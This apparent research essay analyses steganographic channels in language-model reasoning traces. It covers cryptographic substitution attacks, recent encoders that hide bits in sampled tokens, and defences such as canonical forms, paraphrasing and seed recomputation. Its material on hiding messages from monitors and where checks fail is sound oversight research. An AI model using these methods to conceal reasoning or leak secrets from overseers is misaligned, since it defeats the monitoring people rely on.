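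The attacker's program takes the user's key and message and contains the attacker's own key. Its ciphertexts have to decrypt normally, and even a user who knows the encryption key should be unable to tell them from honest ones. The attacker wants to recover the user's key from the ciphertexts alone.

Many encryption methods start with an initialisation vector (IV), a random number that appears openly in the ciphertext and makes repeated messages look different. The substitute program can replace the IV with the user's key, encrypted under the attacker's key, which leaks a 128-bit key in a single ciphertext. However, if the system restarts and the program does this again, the user may notice that the IV has repeated.

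Bellare and colleagues avoid this with a version that needs no memory. Each IV is an encryption of one bit of the user's key, the position of that bit and random padding. The program picks the positions at random, so the attacker needs about 128 × ln 128, or 620, ciphertexts to see every position.

Bellare and colleagues' biased-ciphertext attack also works when the IV is not visible. The program chooses its random numbers so that a keyed function of the ciphertext equals the next bit of the user's key, so 128 ciphertexts reveal the whole key. The attack is close to Alice's one-bit method with a counter. Bellare and colleagues prove that it is undetectable even if the encryption method uses as few as 7 random bits per message. Their proof assumes that different random numbers give different ciphertexts.

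Berndt objects that the program generally has to draw ciphertexts repeatedly until it finds a suitable one, and that this only approximates the distribution used in the proof. The correction adds a term that depends on the min-entropy of the ciphertexts, but it makes little difference in practice because typical methods use 96 to 128 random bits.

| Attack | Ciphertexts to leak a 128-bit key | Works on | Needs memory |
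|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced IV | 1 | Schemes with a visible random IV | Yes |
| Replaced IV, one key bit at a time | about 620 | Schemes with a visible random IV | No |
| Biased ciphertexts | 128 | Schemes where different random numbers give different ciphertexts | Yes |
| Berndt's general method | 16,384 | Any randomised program with enough min-entropy | No |

#### Why these attacks are steganography

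Berndt proves that a substitution attack on an encryption scheme is a steganographic method for a channel in which the first document is a user's key, the next ones are messages, and the rest are ciphertexts distributed like the honest program's. The key and messages are part of the history, so the overseer knows them, as a user testing the program would.

An attacker can build a substitute encryption program around a steganographic encoder for this channel. Whenever the encoder needs a sample of ordinary text, the substitute runs the honest encryption program on the user's message and returns the ciphertext to the encoder. Any test that detects the substitute also distinguishes stegotext from ordinary ciphertexts, so the attack is at least as hard to detect as the encoder.

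In the other direction, an encoder for the channel generates an honest key and random messages, then has the substitute program encrypt the messages. The receiver runs the attacker's extraction program on the ciphertexts. Again, any test that detected the hidden message would also expose the substitute.

Berndt extends the argument beyond encryption by defining the channel as any efficient program that takes a secret and an input and makes random choices. If the program's outputs have enough min-entropy, his general method can hide messages in them. He also proves that, if one-way functions exist, an attack designed to work on every encryption scheme without knowledge of the scheme's internals can hide only a logarithmic number of bits per ciphertext. The attack that replaces the IV leaks far more per ciphertext because it relies on knowing where the random number appears.

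#### An overseer who can restart the program

Berndt follows Bellare, Jaeger and Kane (2015) in requiring that the attack keep no state between outputs. According to Berndt, their attack works against any randomised encryption scheme with enough min-entropy. The overseer can set the program's internal state at will, so a counter would be useless.

This helps the overseer when the format has little entropy. Without a fresh counter value each time, the two-draw method skews the choice between two equally likely outputs for half of all keys, and an overseer who keeps repeating the same request can detect the skew by counting outputs. If the outputs have a hundred bits of min-entropy, the overseer almost never sees the same one twice, so counting doesn't help.

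Berndt therefore states that no attack of this kind is possible if the min-entropy grows more slowly than the logarithm of the key length. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a sender can use even a 99:1 choice, because that theorem assumes Alice has a counter the overseer can't reset. So for a narrow reasoning format, an overseer who can restart the whole system from a saved state has a large advantage over one who only reads the traces.

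### One valid output for each input

Bellare and colleagues also show that encryption schemes with unique ciphertexts prevent substitution attacks. In such a scheme, for every key, message, piece of accompanying data and state of the receiver's program, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message. They prove that the attacker's advantage against these schemes is zero. Even with the key built into the substitute program, the attacker can't tell whether a user is running it or the honest one, and so learns nothing from the substitution.

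The theorem's one condition is decryptability, which means that the ordinary program correctly decrypts every ciphertext the substitute produces. The substitute must therefore produce a ciphertext that decrypts to the user's message. Only one such ciphertext exists, and the honest program produces it too, so the two programs have identical output.

Making the honest encryption program deterministic isn't enough to stop a substitute from leaking the key. Suppose the honest program always adds eight zero bits to the end of the ciphertext, and the decryption program ignores them. A substitute could put eight encrypted key bits there and leak a 128-bit key in sixteen messages, all of which would decrypt normally. To make the ciphertext unique, the decryption program has to reject every ending except the zeros.

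Berndt proves a similar result for deterministic schemes and describes it as exactly the theorem of Bellare and colleagues, but the two results give different protection. In his setting, the overseer knows the user's key and can detect the altered ending by recomputing the ciphertext. With unique ciphertexts, ordinary decryption is a sufficient check.

The same is true of signatures. In *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015) studied programs that replace the signing algorithm. According to Berndt, they found that every scheme in which different random numbers give different signatures is open to attack, whereas schemes with exactly one valid signature per text resist it, as long as the substitute program always produces valid signatures. Bellare and Hoang (2015) extended the idea of unique ciphertexts to public-key encryption.

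Berndt mentions later criticism that the encryption result depends crucially on decryptability. Decryptability must hold for every message, so the theorem doesn't cover a substitute that follows the real algorithm except on one secret 128-bit trigger, for which it outputs the user's key instead of a ciphertext. Users would practically never encrypt the trigger by chance, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the attack, but the attacker could carry it out by getting a user to encrypt the trigger.

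Bellare and colleagues also leave out timing. A substitute could encode the key in slight delays to its ciphertexts, even if every ciphertext is unique.

### What uniqueness would require of a reasoning trace

In a reasoning format, the prompt corresponds to the key and message, the trace to the ciphertext, and the format's checker to the decryption program. Uniqueness would mean that the checker accepts exactly one trace for each prompt. Decryptability would correspond to requiring every trace to pass the checker before anyone else can read it. If the checker runs on only a sample of the traces, or if rejected traces remain visible in a log, a sender can put messages in traces that break the rules.

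A fixed program run on a fixed input without random choices has only one correct execution trace, because each line follows from the line before. A checker can recompute every line and reject any deviation. But the checker then does the whole computation itself, so it could have produced the trace without the model.

A proof is different because the model has to search for it. Most theorems have many proofs, and a checker can confirm that one is valid without knowing the others. To make the proof unique, a designer might accept only the shortest, breaking ties alphabetically. The checker would then have to establish that there is no shorter proof, and no alphabetically earlier one of the same length. For a proof of 40 symbols from an alphabet of 32, trying the alternatives could mean testing about 2^200 strings. The model would have to solve the same problem to find the one acceptable proof.

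Encryption avoids this difficulty because designers choose the function that turns a key, a message and a counter into the ciphertext. The sender computes the result directly, and the receiver can check it just as quickly. This is why Bellare and colleagues can convert practical encryption schemes to unique ciphertexts with little overhead. If a designer had such a function for the steps of a reasoning problem, a model would not need to search for them.

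Uniqueness is more practical for the parts of a trace that don't depend on solving the problem. In the toy format, the checker can enforce fixed names and a fixed order for the numbers and steps just by reading the trace. These rules amount to a canonical form and leave only the choice among the four solution routes, which is 2 bits.

Removing the last 2 bits is harder. If the model had to use the first route that works, a checker that saw the third route would have to establish that the first two fail. The checker can do that if the designer has listed the four routes beforehand, but nobody has such a list for an open-ended problem, so a sender can still hide information in the choice of route.

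## Experiments with language models: entropy present and entropy used

Even a format that fixes the names and the order of the steps usually leaves a choice of route, and so some entropy. A hidden message can't have more bits than that entropy, but a sender may use only part of it. In their basic forms, Meteor and Discop, two early provably secure encoders for language models, left more than a quarter of the entropy unused, and sometimes more than half. Three newer methods, based on range coding, list decoding and sampling alone, leave between almost nothing and 9% unused, at least in ordinary prose.

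### Compression in reverse

Suppose a model is about to write the next word of an argument and considers four tokens. A compression program would give the likely ones short codewords:

| Token | Probability | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| so | 1/2 | 0 |
| then | 1/4 | 10 |
| hence | 1/8 | 110 |
| thus | 1/8 | 111 |

The average codeword has ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy of the choice. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a program can turn any string of bits back into tokens without separators.

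Alice encrypts her message and runs the decompression program on the result. If the encrypted bits are 110010, she gets "hence" (110), "so" (0) and "then" (10). Encrypted bits look like coin flips, so "so" comes up half the time, "then" a quarter and "hence" an eighth. Her text therefore has the model's distribution. Bob compresses the text to recover the encrypted bits. Each token hides 1.75 bits on average, the most the entropy allows.

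Pang credits Barron, Chen and Wornell with first describing this duality between hiding information and source coding (compression). The duality depends on access to the probabilities, which a black-box encoder doesn't have.

The example works perfectly because every probability is a power of one half. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the best code of this kind would have the same codeword lengths, so Alice would still send the four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The relative entropy between the two distributions is about 0.05 bits per token, or more than 5 bits over 100 tokens. Cachin's bound then guarantees Alice only a 2.5% chance of escaping detection by an overseer who never accuses an innocent sender.

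The mismatch is worse when one token is nearly certain, because even the shortest codeword gives it a probability of only one half. Near-certain tokens are common in strict formats, so an overseer would soon notice this method there.

Encoding many tokens together solves the rounding problem. If all 2^128 possible 128-bit messages are lined up in a row, the first token selects a stretch whose length is proportional to the token's probability, the second selects part of that stretch, and so on. After a series of tokens whose joint probability is 2^−128, about one message is left. A token with probability 0.99 narrows the remaining stretch by only 1%, but it still contributes 0.0145 bits. Arithmetic coding and range coding, two standard compression methods, use this idea.

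### What the earlier encoders wasted

Ziegler, Deng and Rush applied arithmetic coding to language models in 2019. Their method uses nearly all the entropy, but rounding still distorts the distribution slightly, and it reuses the same random bits for several tokens. The provably secure methods that followed gave up some capacity to avoid such problems:

- **Meteor** (2021) re-encrypts the rest of the message after every token. It can hide only the leading bits that all messages compatible with the chosen token have in common, and sometimes there are none.
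- **Minimum-entropy coupling** (published as iMEC in 2022) links blocks of message bits to tokens as tightly as the probabilities permit. It is slow with large vocabularies, and Bob sometimes decodes bits wrongly. In Pang's tests, he got between 84% and 99.9% of them right.
- **Discop** (2023) makes several shifted copies of the distribution and lets the message choose between them. If two copies lead to the same token, Bob can't tell which one Alice used, so that choice hides nothing. A variant that reorders the tokens loses less.

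These methods have trouble when one token is much more likely than the rest. For Discop without reordering, the limit is the min-entropy instead of the Shannon entropy. In the toy format, the model writes two numbers in the usual order 95% of the time, so that limit is 0.07 bits per choice, about a quarter of the 0.29 bits of Shannon entropy.

### Three recent experiments

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, use the row-of-messages principle but identify two flaws in its simplest form. First, the row consists of separate messages, so a token with probability 0.65 gets 42,599 of 65,536 places, slightly more than 65%. Second, the same message determines every token, and no new randomness is added. They therefore shift Alice's position in the remaining stretch by a fresh random amount before each token. The amounts come from the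 shared key, so Bob can undo the shifts. Alice's position is then equally likely to be anywhere in the stretch, and each token appears with exactly the probability the model gives it, except for any difference caused by the shifts being pseudorandom rather than truly random.

The experiments tested the method on three models, with 1,000 prompts for each. Each prompt was the first ten words of a random web text, and each generated text hid 128 random bits. The models sampled from their full vocabulary at temperature 1.

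| Model | Entropy (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Entropy utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 99.98% |
| OPT-1.3b | 4.67 | 4.70 | 100.67% |
| Llama-2-7b | 3.52 | 3.57 | 101.41% |

Yan and Murawaki attribute the values above 100% to sampling bias from finite data. The method may also contribute, because the text stops as soon as Bob can identify the message, so its length gives him some information that the token entropies don't include. On Llama-2-7b the excess falls to 0.04% for messages of 8,192 bits, which is what we would expect if the length gave him a bit or two regardless of message size.

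The shifts matter more for the proof than for the measured figures, since the average relative entropy on GPT-2 was already around 10^−14 bits per token without them.

*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) takes a different approach for models whose next token is often nearly certain. Alice and Bob keep a list of up to about a million candidate messages. At each step, they use their shared key to draw a random token for each candidate independently from the model's next-token distribution. Alice sends the token drawn for the true message, and both cross out every candidate with a different token. A token with probability p leaves roughly a fraction p of the list, so Bob learns about log2(1/p) bits even if many candidates remain. When the list gets short, they extend the remaining candidates with further message bits. Bob identifies the right candidate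 by a known suffix at the end of the message.

Their experiment used Mistral v0.3, Qwen2 and Llama3, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, to generate 1,000 texts per model in response to everyday questions and instructions. Utilisation was 98.4%, 99.1% and 99.2%, respectively, but the texts held only 0.79, 1.60 and 0.67 hidden bits per token because these models' answers are far more predictable than GPT-2's web text.

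Reliable decoding may reduce utilisation slightly more than these figures suggest. Pang and Bai bound the error at less than one in a million, but that is the chance that one particular wrong candidate matches the 20-bit suffix. Hundreds of thousands of wrong candidates can remain, so a false match among them shouldn't be rare, although they report no decoding errors in their tests. If a safe margin took another 20 bits, a 500-bit message would lose about 4% of its utilisation.

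Pang's 2025 sampling method works in a similar way without access to the probabilities. It needs only a model service that accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that the same request returns the same token. Alice and Bob rerun the model with seeds derived from their key. With at most 512 candidates, utilisation was 91–94% on Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama3. This is consistent with the limits on black-box encoders, because a token hides a few bits at most, so 512 draws are enough, and because Bob can repeat Alice's draws, which he can't do in the black-box model.

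Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't close the channel if the provider offers reproducible sampling. But Pang notes that providers such as OpenAI and Qwen promise only their best effort to return the same output for the same seed.

The next table compares the methods on the most unpredictable texts in these studies, which GPT-2 generated in Yan and Murawaki's tests, and the most predictable, which Llama3 generated in Pang and Bai's tests. SparSamp (2025) is another method that collects information over several tokens.

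| Method | GPT-2, web text (about 5.9 bits per token) | Llama3, answers (about 0.7 bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 72% | 54% |
| Discop | 39% | 48% |
| Discop, reordered | 95% | 77% |
| SparSamp | 97% | 93% |
| Range coding | 99.98% | not tested |
| List decoding | not tested | 99% |

The two studies calculate utilisation slightly differently. Yan and Murawaki divide by the average entropy of the next-token distributions, while Pang and Bai divide by the information content of the text actually sent. The difference should be small over many texts.

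### How good is the evidence for security?

The main evidence that these texts are undetectable is the proof that each token keeps its probability. Researchers also trained classifiers to separate stegotexts from ordinary output. For range coding, the classifiers were 47.7% to 52.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people who judged 500 texts per model did no better. These tests could have revealed only a gross error. In Pang and Bai's experiment, the classifiers' average F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) ranged from 50% to 55% for methods with security proofs, with a spread of 2 to 4 points between runs.

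Timing doesn't reveal much either. List decoding took 0.053 seconds per token on Mistral, and ordinary sampling took 0.055.

However, matching the probability of every token isn't enough if the text ends in the wrong place. Yan and Murawaki's program stops once it has hidden the message, and several of its published samples break off mid-sentence. For a fair comparison, they cut the ordinary texts to the same length. In their proof, they argue that an efficient overseer couldn't work out the probability of stopping without the sender's internal state or details of the model.

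The overseer assumed in the theory has the model. It could add up log2(1/p) over the tokens of each text and notice that many texts end close to 128 bits, while the totals for ordinary texts vary widely. A strict format makes the problem more obvious because a trace cut off in the middle fails to parse. Pang's 2025 method avoids this weakness by continuing until the model ends the text or reaches the length limit.

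### Several token sequences can spell the same text

The calculations so far assume that Bob sees the tokens, but usually he sees only the text and has to split it into tokens himself. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "mistrust", which a model can write as one token or as "mis" followed by "trust". If Bob picks the wrong split, he feeds the model a different history, gets different probabilities and loses the rest of the message.

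This also lowers the entropy bound. The probability of a visible text v is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it:

P(v) = Σ P(s), over all token sequences s that spell v.

A secure method has to preserve these probabilities, so Feng and colleagues conclude that it can hide at most H(V) bits per text on average, where H(V) is the entropy of the visible texts. By the chain rule for entropy,

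H(token sequences) = H(V) + H(token sequences | V).

The last term is the uncertainty about the split that remains for someone who has read the text.

Suppose a model writes "mistrust" as one token with probability 0.3 and as two tokens with probability 0.1, and writes another word with probability 0.6. The three token sequences have an entropy of 1.30 bits. A reader sees only two possible words, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so the visible text has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The other 0.33 bits come from how "mistrust" is split into tokens, and Alice can't use them if Bob sees only the words.

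The earlier estimate for real decoders, the sum of the masked tokens' entropies, is therefore an upper limit for a receiver who sees only text. If a log stores the token numbers, the full estimate applies. Grammar masks don't necessarily remove the difference, because a grammar that accepts the name "mistrust" may let the decoder build it from any tokens that spell it.

#### What it costs to resolve the ambiguity

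The earliest solution for generated text was to delete any candidate token that is a prefix of another. This guarantees that Bob can decode the message but changes the distribution. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a refined version of this method had a relative entropy of 1.8 to 6.25.

SyncPool keeps the distribution intact. It groups tokens that Bob might confuse, such as B, BB and BBD. Alice uses the message to select a group and shared random numbers to select a token within it. The choice of token within the group encodes none of the message, even when later text would have shown Bob which token Alice chose.

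Feng and colleagues waste less entropy by using shared randomness only for token sequences that spell exactly the same text so far. They keep the longer alternatives open for the next step, where Bob can tell them apart. They lose only the information that the shared random choice gives about the rest of the text. If the model continues the same way after "mistrust" and after "mis" + "trust", they lose nothing.

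To check how similar the continuations are, they collected 1,000 ambiguous cases for each model and compared the next-token distributions after the different splits. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.003, so the choice of split usually has very little effect on the next-token distribution.

For the main experiment, Llama3-8B continued English film reviews and Qwen2.5-7B continued Chinese film comments. There were 50 prompts per language and 100 hidden messages for each prompt and setting. The models could choose only from the k most likely tokens at each step, a restriction known as top-k sampling. These are the results with Discop as the encoder and k = 128, in hidden bits per token:

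| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity ignored | 2.82 | 2.53 |
| SyncPool | 0.95 | 1.88 |
| Feng and colleagues | 2.66 | 2.38 |

The first row is only a benchmark, since Bob couldn't always decode those texts. The new method reached between 94% and 100% of the benchmark across all the settings in both languages. So in prose, a careful sender seems to lose only a few per cent of the capacity to ambiguous tokens. The method does need more computation. In the English test with k = 128, the program ran the model more than twice for every token in the finished text.

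Bob also has to reproduce Alice's probabilities. Yan and Murawaki warn that the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and that even small differences may cause Bob to extract the wrong message. An overseer who reruns a model to check its output faces the same problem.

### Measured entropy depends on the task

The average of log2(1/p) over sampled tokens reliably estimates the entropy only if the texts come from the deployed decoder. For text by a person or another model, the average also includes the mismatch between that writer and the model.

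Papers often report perplexity instead, which for a single text is 2 to the power of this average. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to 1 bit per token. But converting an average perplexity over many texts overstates the entropy, because a few unpredictable texts raise the average. Pang and Bai's stegotexts from Mistral have a mean perplexity of 2.11, which would correspond to 1.08 bits per token, but they report an entropy of 0.80.

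Their entropy figures also need checking, because the formula they print multiplies each term by the token's probability, which sampling has already accounted for. Taken literally, the formula would give 0.47 bits for the four-token example instead of 1.75. The published values are probably still ordinary entropies, because dividing the hidden bits per token by the utilisation gives 0.81 for list decoding on Mistral, almost the same as the 0.80 in their table.

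These are the entropies per token that the studies report for ordinary sampling at temperature 1:

| Text | Model | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Web text continued from ten words | GPT-2 | 5.86 |
| | OPT-1.3b | 4.59 |
| | Llama-2-7b | 3.46 |
| Answers to questions (Pang) | Mistral | 0.95 |
| | Qwen2 | 2.08 |
| | Llama3 | 0.69 |
| Chinese social-media text (Pang) | Mistral | 2.20 |
| | Qwen2 | 3.57 |
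| | Llama3 | 1.33 |

For the same model, the social-media prompts produced 1.7 to 2.3 times as much entropy per token as the questions. Entropy also varied between similar tasks, with Qwen2 producing 2.08 bits per token in Pang's question-answering test but 1.56 in Pang and Bai's. A designer therefore can't infer entropy from the model alone, because it also depends on the prompts and settings.

Lowering the temperature or limiting the number of candidate tokens reduces the capacity. Halving the temperature lowers the entropy of the four-token example from 1.75 to 1.19 bits. In Feng and colleagues' English test, the benchmark fell from 2.82 to 1.72 hidden bits per token when they lowered k, the number of candidates, from 128 to 16.

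It's harder to isolate the effect of post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and answer questions. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, Llama3's continuations of film reviews could carry more than 2.6 hidden bits per token, even with only 128 candidates per step. In Pang and Bai's experiments, its answers to questions could carry only 0.67. Post-training may explain part of this fourfold difference, but so may the task and the chat formatting of the prompts. Separating these effects would require giving the same prompts to versions of a model from before and after post-training, with the same decoder.

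### From prose to restricted formats

The experiments covered web text, answers to questions, social-media text and film reviews. They didn't include source code, structured data such as JSON, proof scripts or symbolic traces, so their entropies per token are weak evidence about those formats. Source code might have long predictable stretches and then a free choice of name, while a proof script could allow several lemmas at one line and none at the next. The average entropy per token depends on how often such choices occur and how strongly the model prefers one option.

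The models are another limitation. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest models in these tests have about 8 billion parameters. A current frontier model trained on a particular reasoning format may be much more predictable in that format, or may be able to solve each problem in more ways.

The high utilisation is more likely to carry over to restricted formats. Pang and Bai point out that their method makes no special assumptions about the distribution. Range coding doesn't either, so both can work equally well with next-token probabilities before or after masking. A token the grammar forces has probability 1 and therefore no entropy, so it hides no data but doesn't lower utilisation.

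The 5.65 bits per trace calculated earlier for the toy format come to about 0.12 bits per token, well below anything in these experiments. The amount of text needed to hide a 128-bit key, if the sender uses all the entropy, would be roughly as follows:

| Text | Bits per token | Tokens for 128 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | 5.9 | 22 |
| Llama-2-7b, web text | 3.5 | 37 |
| Llama3, answers | 0.67 | 190 |
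| Toy format | 0.12 | 1,090 |

Range coding treats the message as a single unit, so in the toy format Bob couldn't rely on recovering any of the key until the last of the 23 traces arrived.

At such low entropies, some methods no longer guarantee any capacity. Pang and Bai list the published lower limits on capacity at an entropy of H bits per token as ½H − ½ for Meteor and ⅔H − 1/5 for Shimmer, a 2025 method that gathers entropy over several tokens. Both limits are negative at 0.12 bits. By Pang and Bai's formula, list decoding with a million candidates loses only about 0.005 bits per token if the allowed failure probability is one in a million, which would leave more than 95% of the toy format's entropy usable. One step in their proof underestimates the possible error for rare tokens, so this figure still needs an experimental test at low entropy.

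A designer who tests a format with an older encoder could therefore find almost no hidden capacity and wrongly conclude that the channel is closed. Relying on the measured entropy of the traces is safer, because it limits how much any encoder that preserves the distribution can hide, including encoders not yet published.

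## Canonical forms, rewriting and seed checks: how much entropy they remove

To shrink the channel, a designer has to reduce the entropy that reaches the receiver. Tightening the grammar can raise that entropy instead. A program that works on the finished trace is safer. It can rewrite the trace or recompute every token to check whether the decoder chose it.

### One written form for each solution

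A canonical form is one agreed way of writing a trace, into which a converter puts every equivalent trace. For the toy format, the converter needs three steps:

1. In every line, it puts the smaller number first.
2. It sorts the lines by their calculations and ignores the names.
3. It names the results a, b, c and so on, in the new order.

For example, the lines k = 7 + 3, d = 4 × 2 and p = 5 + 1 become a = 1 + 5, b = 2 × 4 and c = 3 + 7. The converter has to sort the lines by their expressions before it assigns new names, because sorting by the original names would let the sender control the order by choosing those names.

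Let X be the trace the model wrote and f(X) the converted one. Since X determines f(X), the chain rule for entropy gives

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)).

The last term can't be negative, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). Traces with the same converted form make up an equivalence class, and the conversion preserves only the choice between classes. In the toy format, the classes are the four solution routes, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

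| What the converter fixes | Log-count (bits) | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2 | 5.65 | 1.26 |
| Names | 25.3 | 5.65 | 1.26 |
| Names and order of the numbers | 17.3 | 3.36 | 0.67 |
| Names, order of the numbers and order of the steps | 2.0 | 1.36 | 0.51 |

After the conversion, a careful sender needs about 94 traces to leak a 128-bit key, up from 23. The effect is much larger for a sender who doesn't mind being caught, who could previously put 61 bits into a single grammatical trace. Now the receiver sees one of only four texts, so no sender can convey more than 2 bits per trace. The converter works without detecting anything and without access to the model.

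Forbidding non-canonical forms can change the probabilities of the routes, while converting traces to canonical form does not. Suppose the model writes its usual route in canonical form only 10% of the time, but writes the three rarer routes that way 90% of the time. If the decoder discards everything that isn't canonical, the usual route falls from 70% to about 21% of the traces, and the entropy of the route rises from 1.36 to 1.99 bits. With conversion, the entropy stays at 1.36 bits.

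The conversion has to happen before the receiver reads the trace. A copy of the original trace in a log, or in another AI agent's input, still has all 5.65 bits. Even an invoice that lists the token count reveals something about the original if equivalent traces differ in length.

The toy format is easy to convert because a program can easily recognise equivalent traces, but this is hard in richer formats. Nobody knows a fast method that decides whether any two logical formulas are equivalent, and no method can exist for programs in a general-purpose language. A designer can instead use a fixed list of rewriting rules. Such a converter still never raises the entropy, but the sender can choose between equivalent traces that the rules fail to match. In the toy format, a converter that didn't treat 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 as equivalent would leave about 3.65 bits. If a converter merges traces that differ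 in substance, the overseer can no longer see how the model solved the problem.

### Rewriting prose

English has no canonical form, but a second model can paraphrase the text. A paraphraser makes random choices of its own, so its output may well have more entropy than the original. This doesn't help Alice as long as those choices are independent of her message. If X is her text and Y the paraphrase, then

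I(M; Y | K) ≤ I(M; X | K),

because Y depends on the message only through X. For a random rewriter, the relevant quantity is therefore this mutual information and not the entropy of the output.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) tested paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 as a defence. Several hiding schemes encoded multiple bits per answer, and paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the schemes that most damaged answer quality got more than 1 bit through. Paraphrasing hardly affected performance on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, but reduced it by 8% on the open-ended instructions of AlpacaEval. These are early results, and a current model might find encodings that survive paraphrasing better.

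If a message is encoded in the meaning of a text, a paraphraser cannot remove it without changing that meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes such semantic channels as robust to paraphrasing by construction. The choice of solution route in the toy format is one such channel.

### What an active overseer can guarantee

Hopper and colleagues analysed rewriting as a game against an overseer who alters documents on their way to Bob. An overseer with unlimited powers could destroy any hidden message by replacing every document with a fresh sample, so the researchers limited the overseer to a list of permitted replacements, such as "change at most 10% of the bits". The overseer has to replace documents one for one, without dropping or reordering any, and wins if Bob decodes the wrong message.

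The damage depends on how many documents the overseer can replace with the same one. For each replacement y, add up the cover probabilities of all documents that the overseer may turn into y. Let d be the largest such total over all replacements and histories. If d = 1, the overseer can at some point send the same y whatever Alice wrote, and Bob learns nothing from it. Hopper and colleagues prove that if d is below 1, Alice can get a message through at a rate arbitrarily close to log2(1/d) bits per document.

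Their method requires a sampler that returns the same document whenever it gets the same random numbers. To send one bit, Alice proceeds as follows:

1. She uses the shared key and counter to compute two sets of random numbers, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1.
2. She runs the sampler on the set for her bit and sends the resulting document.
3. Bob computes both documents and checks which of them the overseer could have turned into the one he received.

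The document for the correct bit always fits. The document for the wrong bit is an independent sample that the overseer has never seen, so it fits by chance with probability at most d. If Alice repeats the bit n times, both series fit with probability at most d^n. For d = 0.7, thirteen repetitions bring this below 1%.

The same reasoning explains the higher rate. Suppose Alice encodes λ bits in a series of n documents. Each of the 2^λ − 1 wrong messages fits the series by accident with probability at most d^n. The expected number of false matches is less than 2^λ × d^n, which stays small as long as λ is somewhat below n × log2(1/d). Trying every message would take too long, so the practical version splits the message into short blocks and adds a check at the end.

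No method can guarantee a higher rate on every channel. Hopper and colleagues show this with uniformly random bit strings in which the overseer may flip a few bits. If the strings are 10 bits long and the overseer may flip at most one bit, any replacement can stand in for 11 of the 1,024 strings, so log2(1/d) is about 6.5 bits. The overseer picks one of the 11 permitted versions at random, and by Shannon's coding theorem no code can reliably send more than about 6.5 bits per string through this noise.

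In the toy format, the overseer might be allowed to replace a trace with any other trace on the same route. A trace on the usual route can replace traces that make up 70% of the cover probability, so d = 0.7 and the guaranteed rate is 0.51 bits per trace. This equals the min-entropy of the converted traces, because d is the probability of the most likely class.

The overseer can't change the route, so a sender who knows the routes' probabilities can still hide 1.36 bits per trace on average, more than the 0.51 bits the general method guarantees. Over a hundred traces, a method designed for these routes could hide about 136 bits, compared with the general method's guarantee of about 51.

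The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to share a key and a counter that never repeats. They must know which replacements the overseer may make, or at least a slightly larger set that still has d below 1. Both must also be able to run the same sampler and get the same results. Hopper and colleagues call the one-bit construction "most likely impractical" and offer it as a proof of possibility.

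An overseer can close the toy channel completely by replacing all four routes with the usual one. The trace is still a correct solution, and d is 1. But the overseer then reads a standard answer that the model may never have considered, which defeats the purpose of having the model write down its reasoning.

### Recomputing every token from its seed

Another approach leaves the trace as it is and removes the randomness behind it. An ordinary decoder gets all its random numbers from a seed, and the proof that Alice can't be detected assumes that the overseer doesn't see these numbers. If someone other than Alice fixes the seed beforehand and the overseer knows it, the model, prompt and seed together allow only one token at each position. The entropy given the seed is zero in principle, even for free English prose. The effect is much like that of an encryption scheme with unique ciphertexts,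 except that the overseer has to run the model to check the output.

Many decoders use the Gumbel-max method to choose a token. From the seed and the position in the text, they compute one random number g(v) for every token v and then select the token with the largest value of

ℓ(v)/T + g(v),

where ℓ(v) is the model's score and T the temperature. If the numbers g(v) follow the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. A verifier who knows the seed can compute the same numbers and find the winner.

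The verifier runs the finished text through the model in a single pass instead of generating it again, which yields the scores at all positions in parallel. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation. After a mismatch, the verifier continues from the token that was actually sent, so one deviation doesn't make all later tokens look wrong.

When a grammar restricts the output, the verifier must also apply the same mask and use up random numbers at the same rate as the decoder. Rinberg and colleagues mention decoders that skip the random draw when filtering leaves only one token. Strict grammars leave only one token very often, and a verifier that still made the draw would use the wrong random numbers from then on.

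#### The freedom that numerical noise leaves

Two honest runs with the same seed don't always produce the same tokens. Computers round intermediate results, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the number of requests a server is handling. This can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that over 98% of tokens match exactly, and that there are usually only two or three alternatives where they don't.

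The amount of noise depends on the system. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 answers to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same seed and arranged them in a tree that branches wherever two answers diverge. About 5% of the points in the tree had two branches, and 0.2% had more than two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, only 0.2% of the points branched.

Engineers can remove most of this noise on fixed hardware with programs that always add numbers in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a verifier could then just test for equality, but they expect services that run on several types of hardware and software to still need statistical tests.

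### How much a thief could still send

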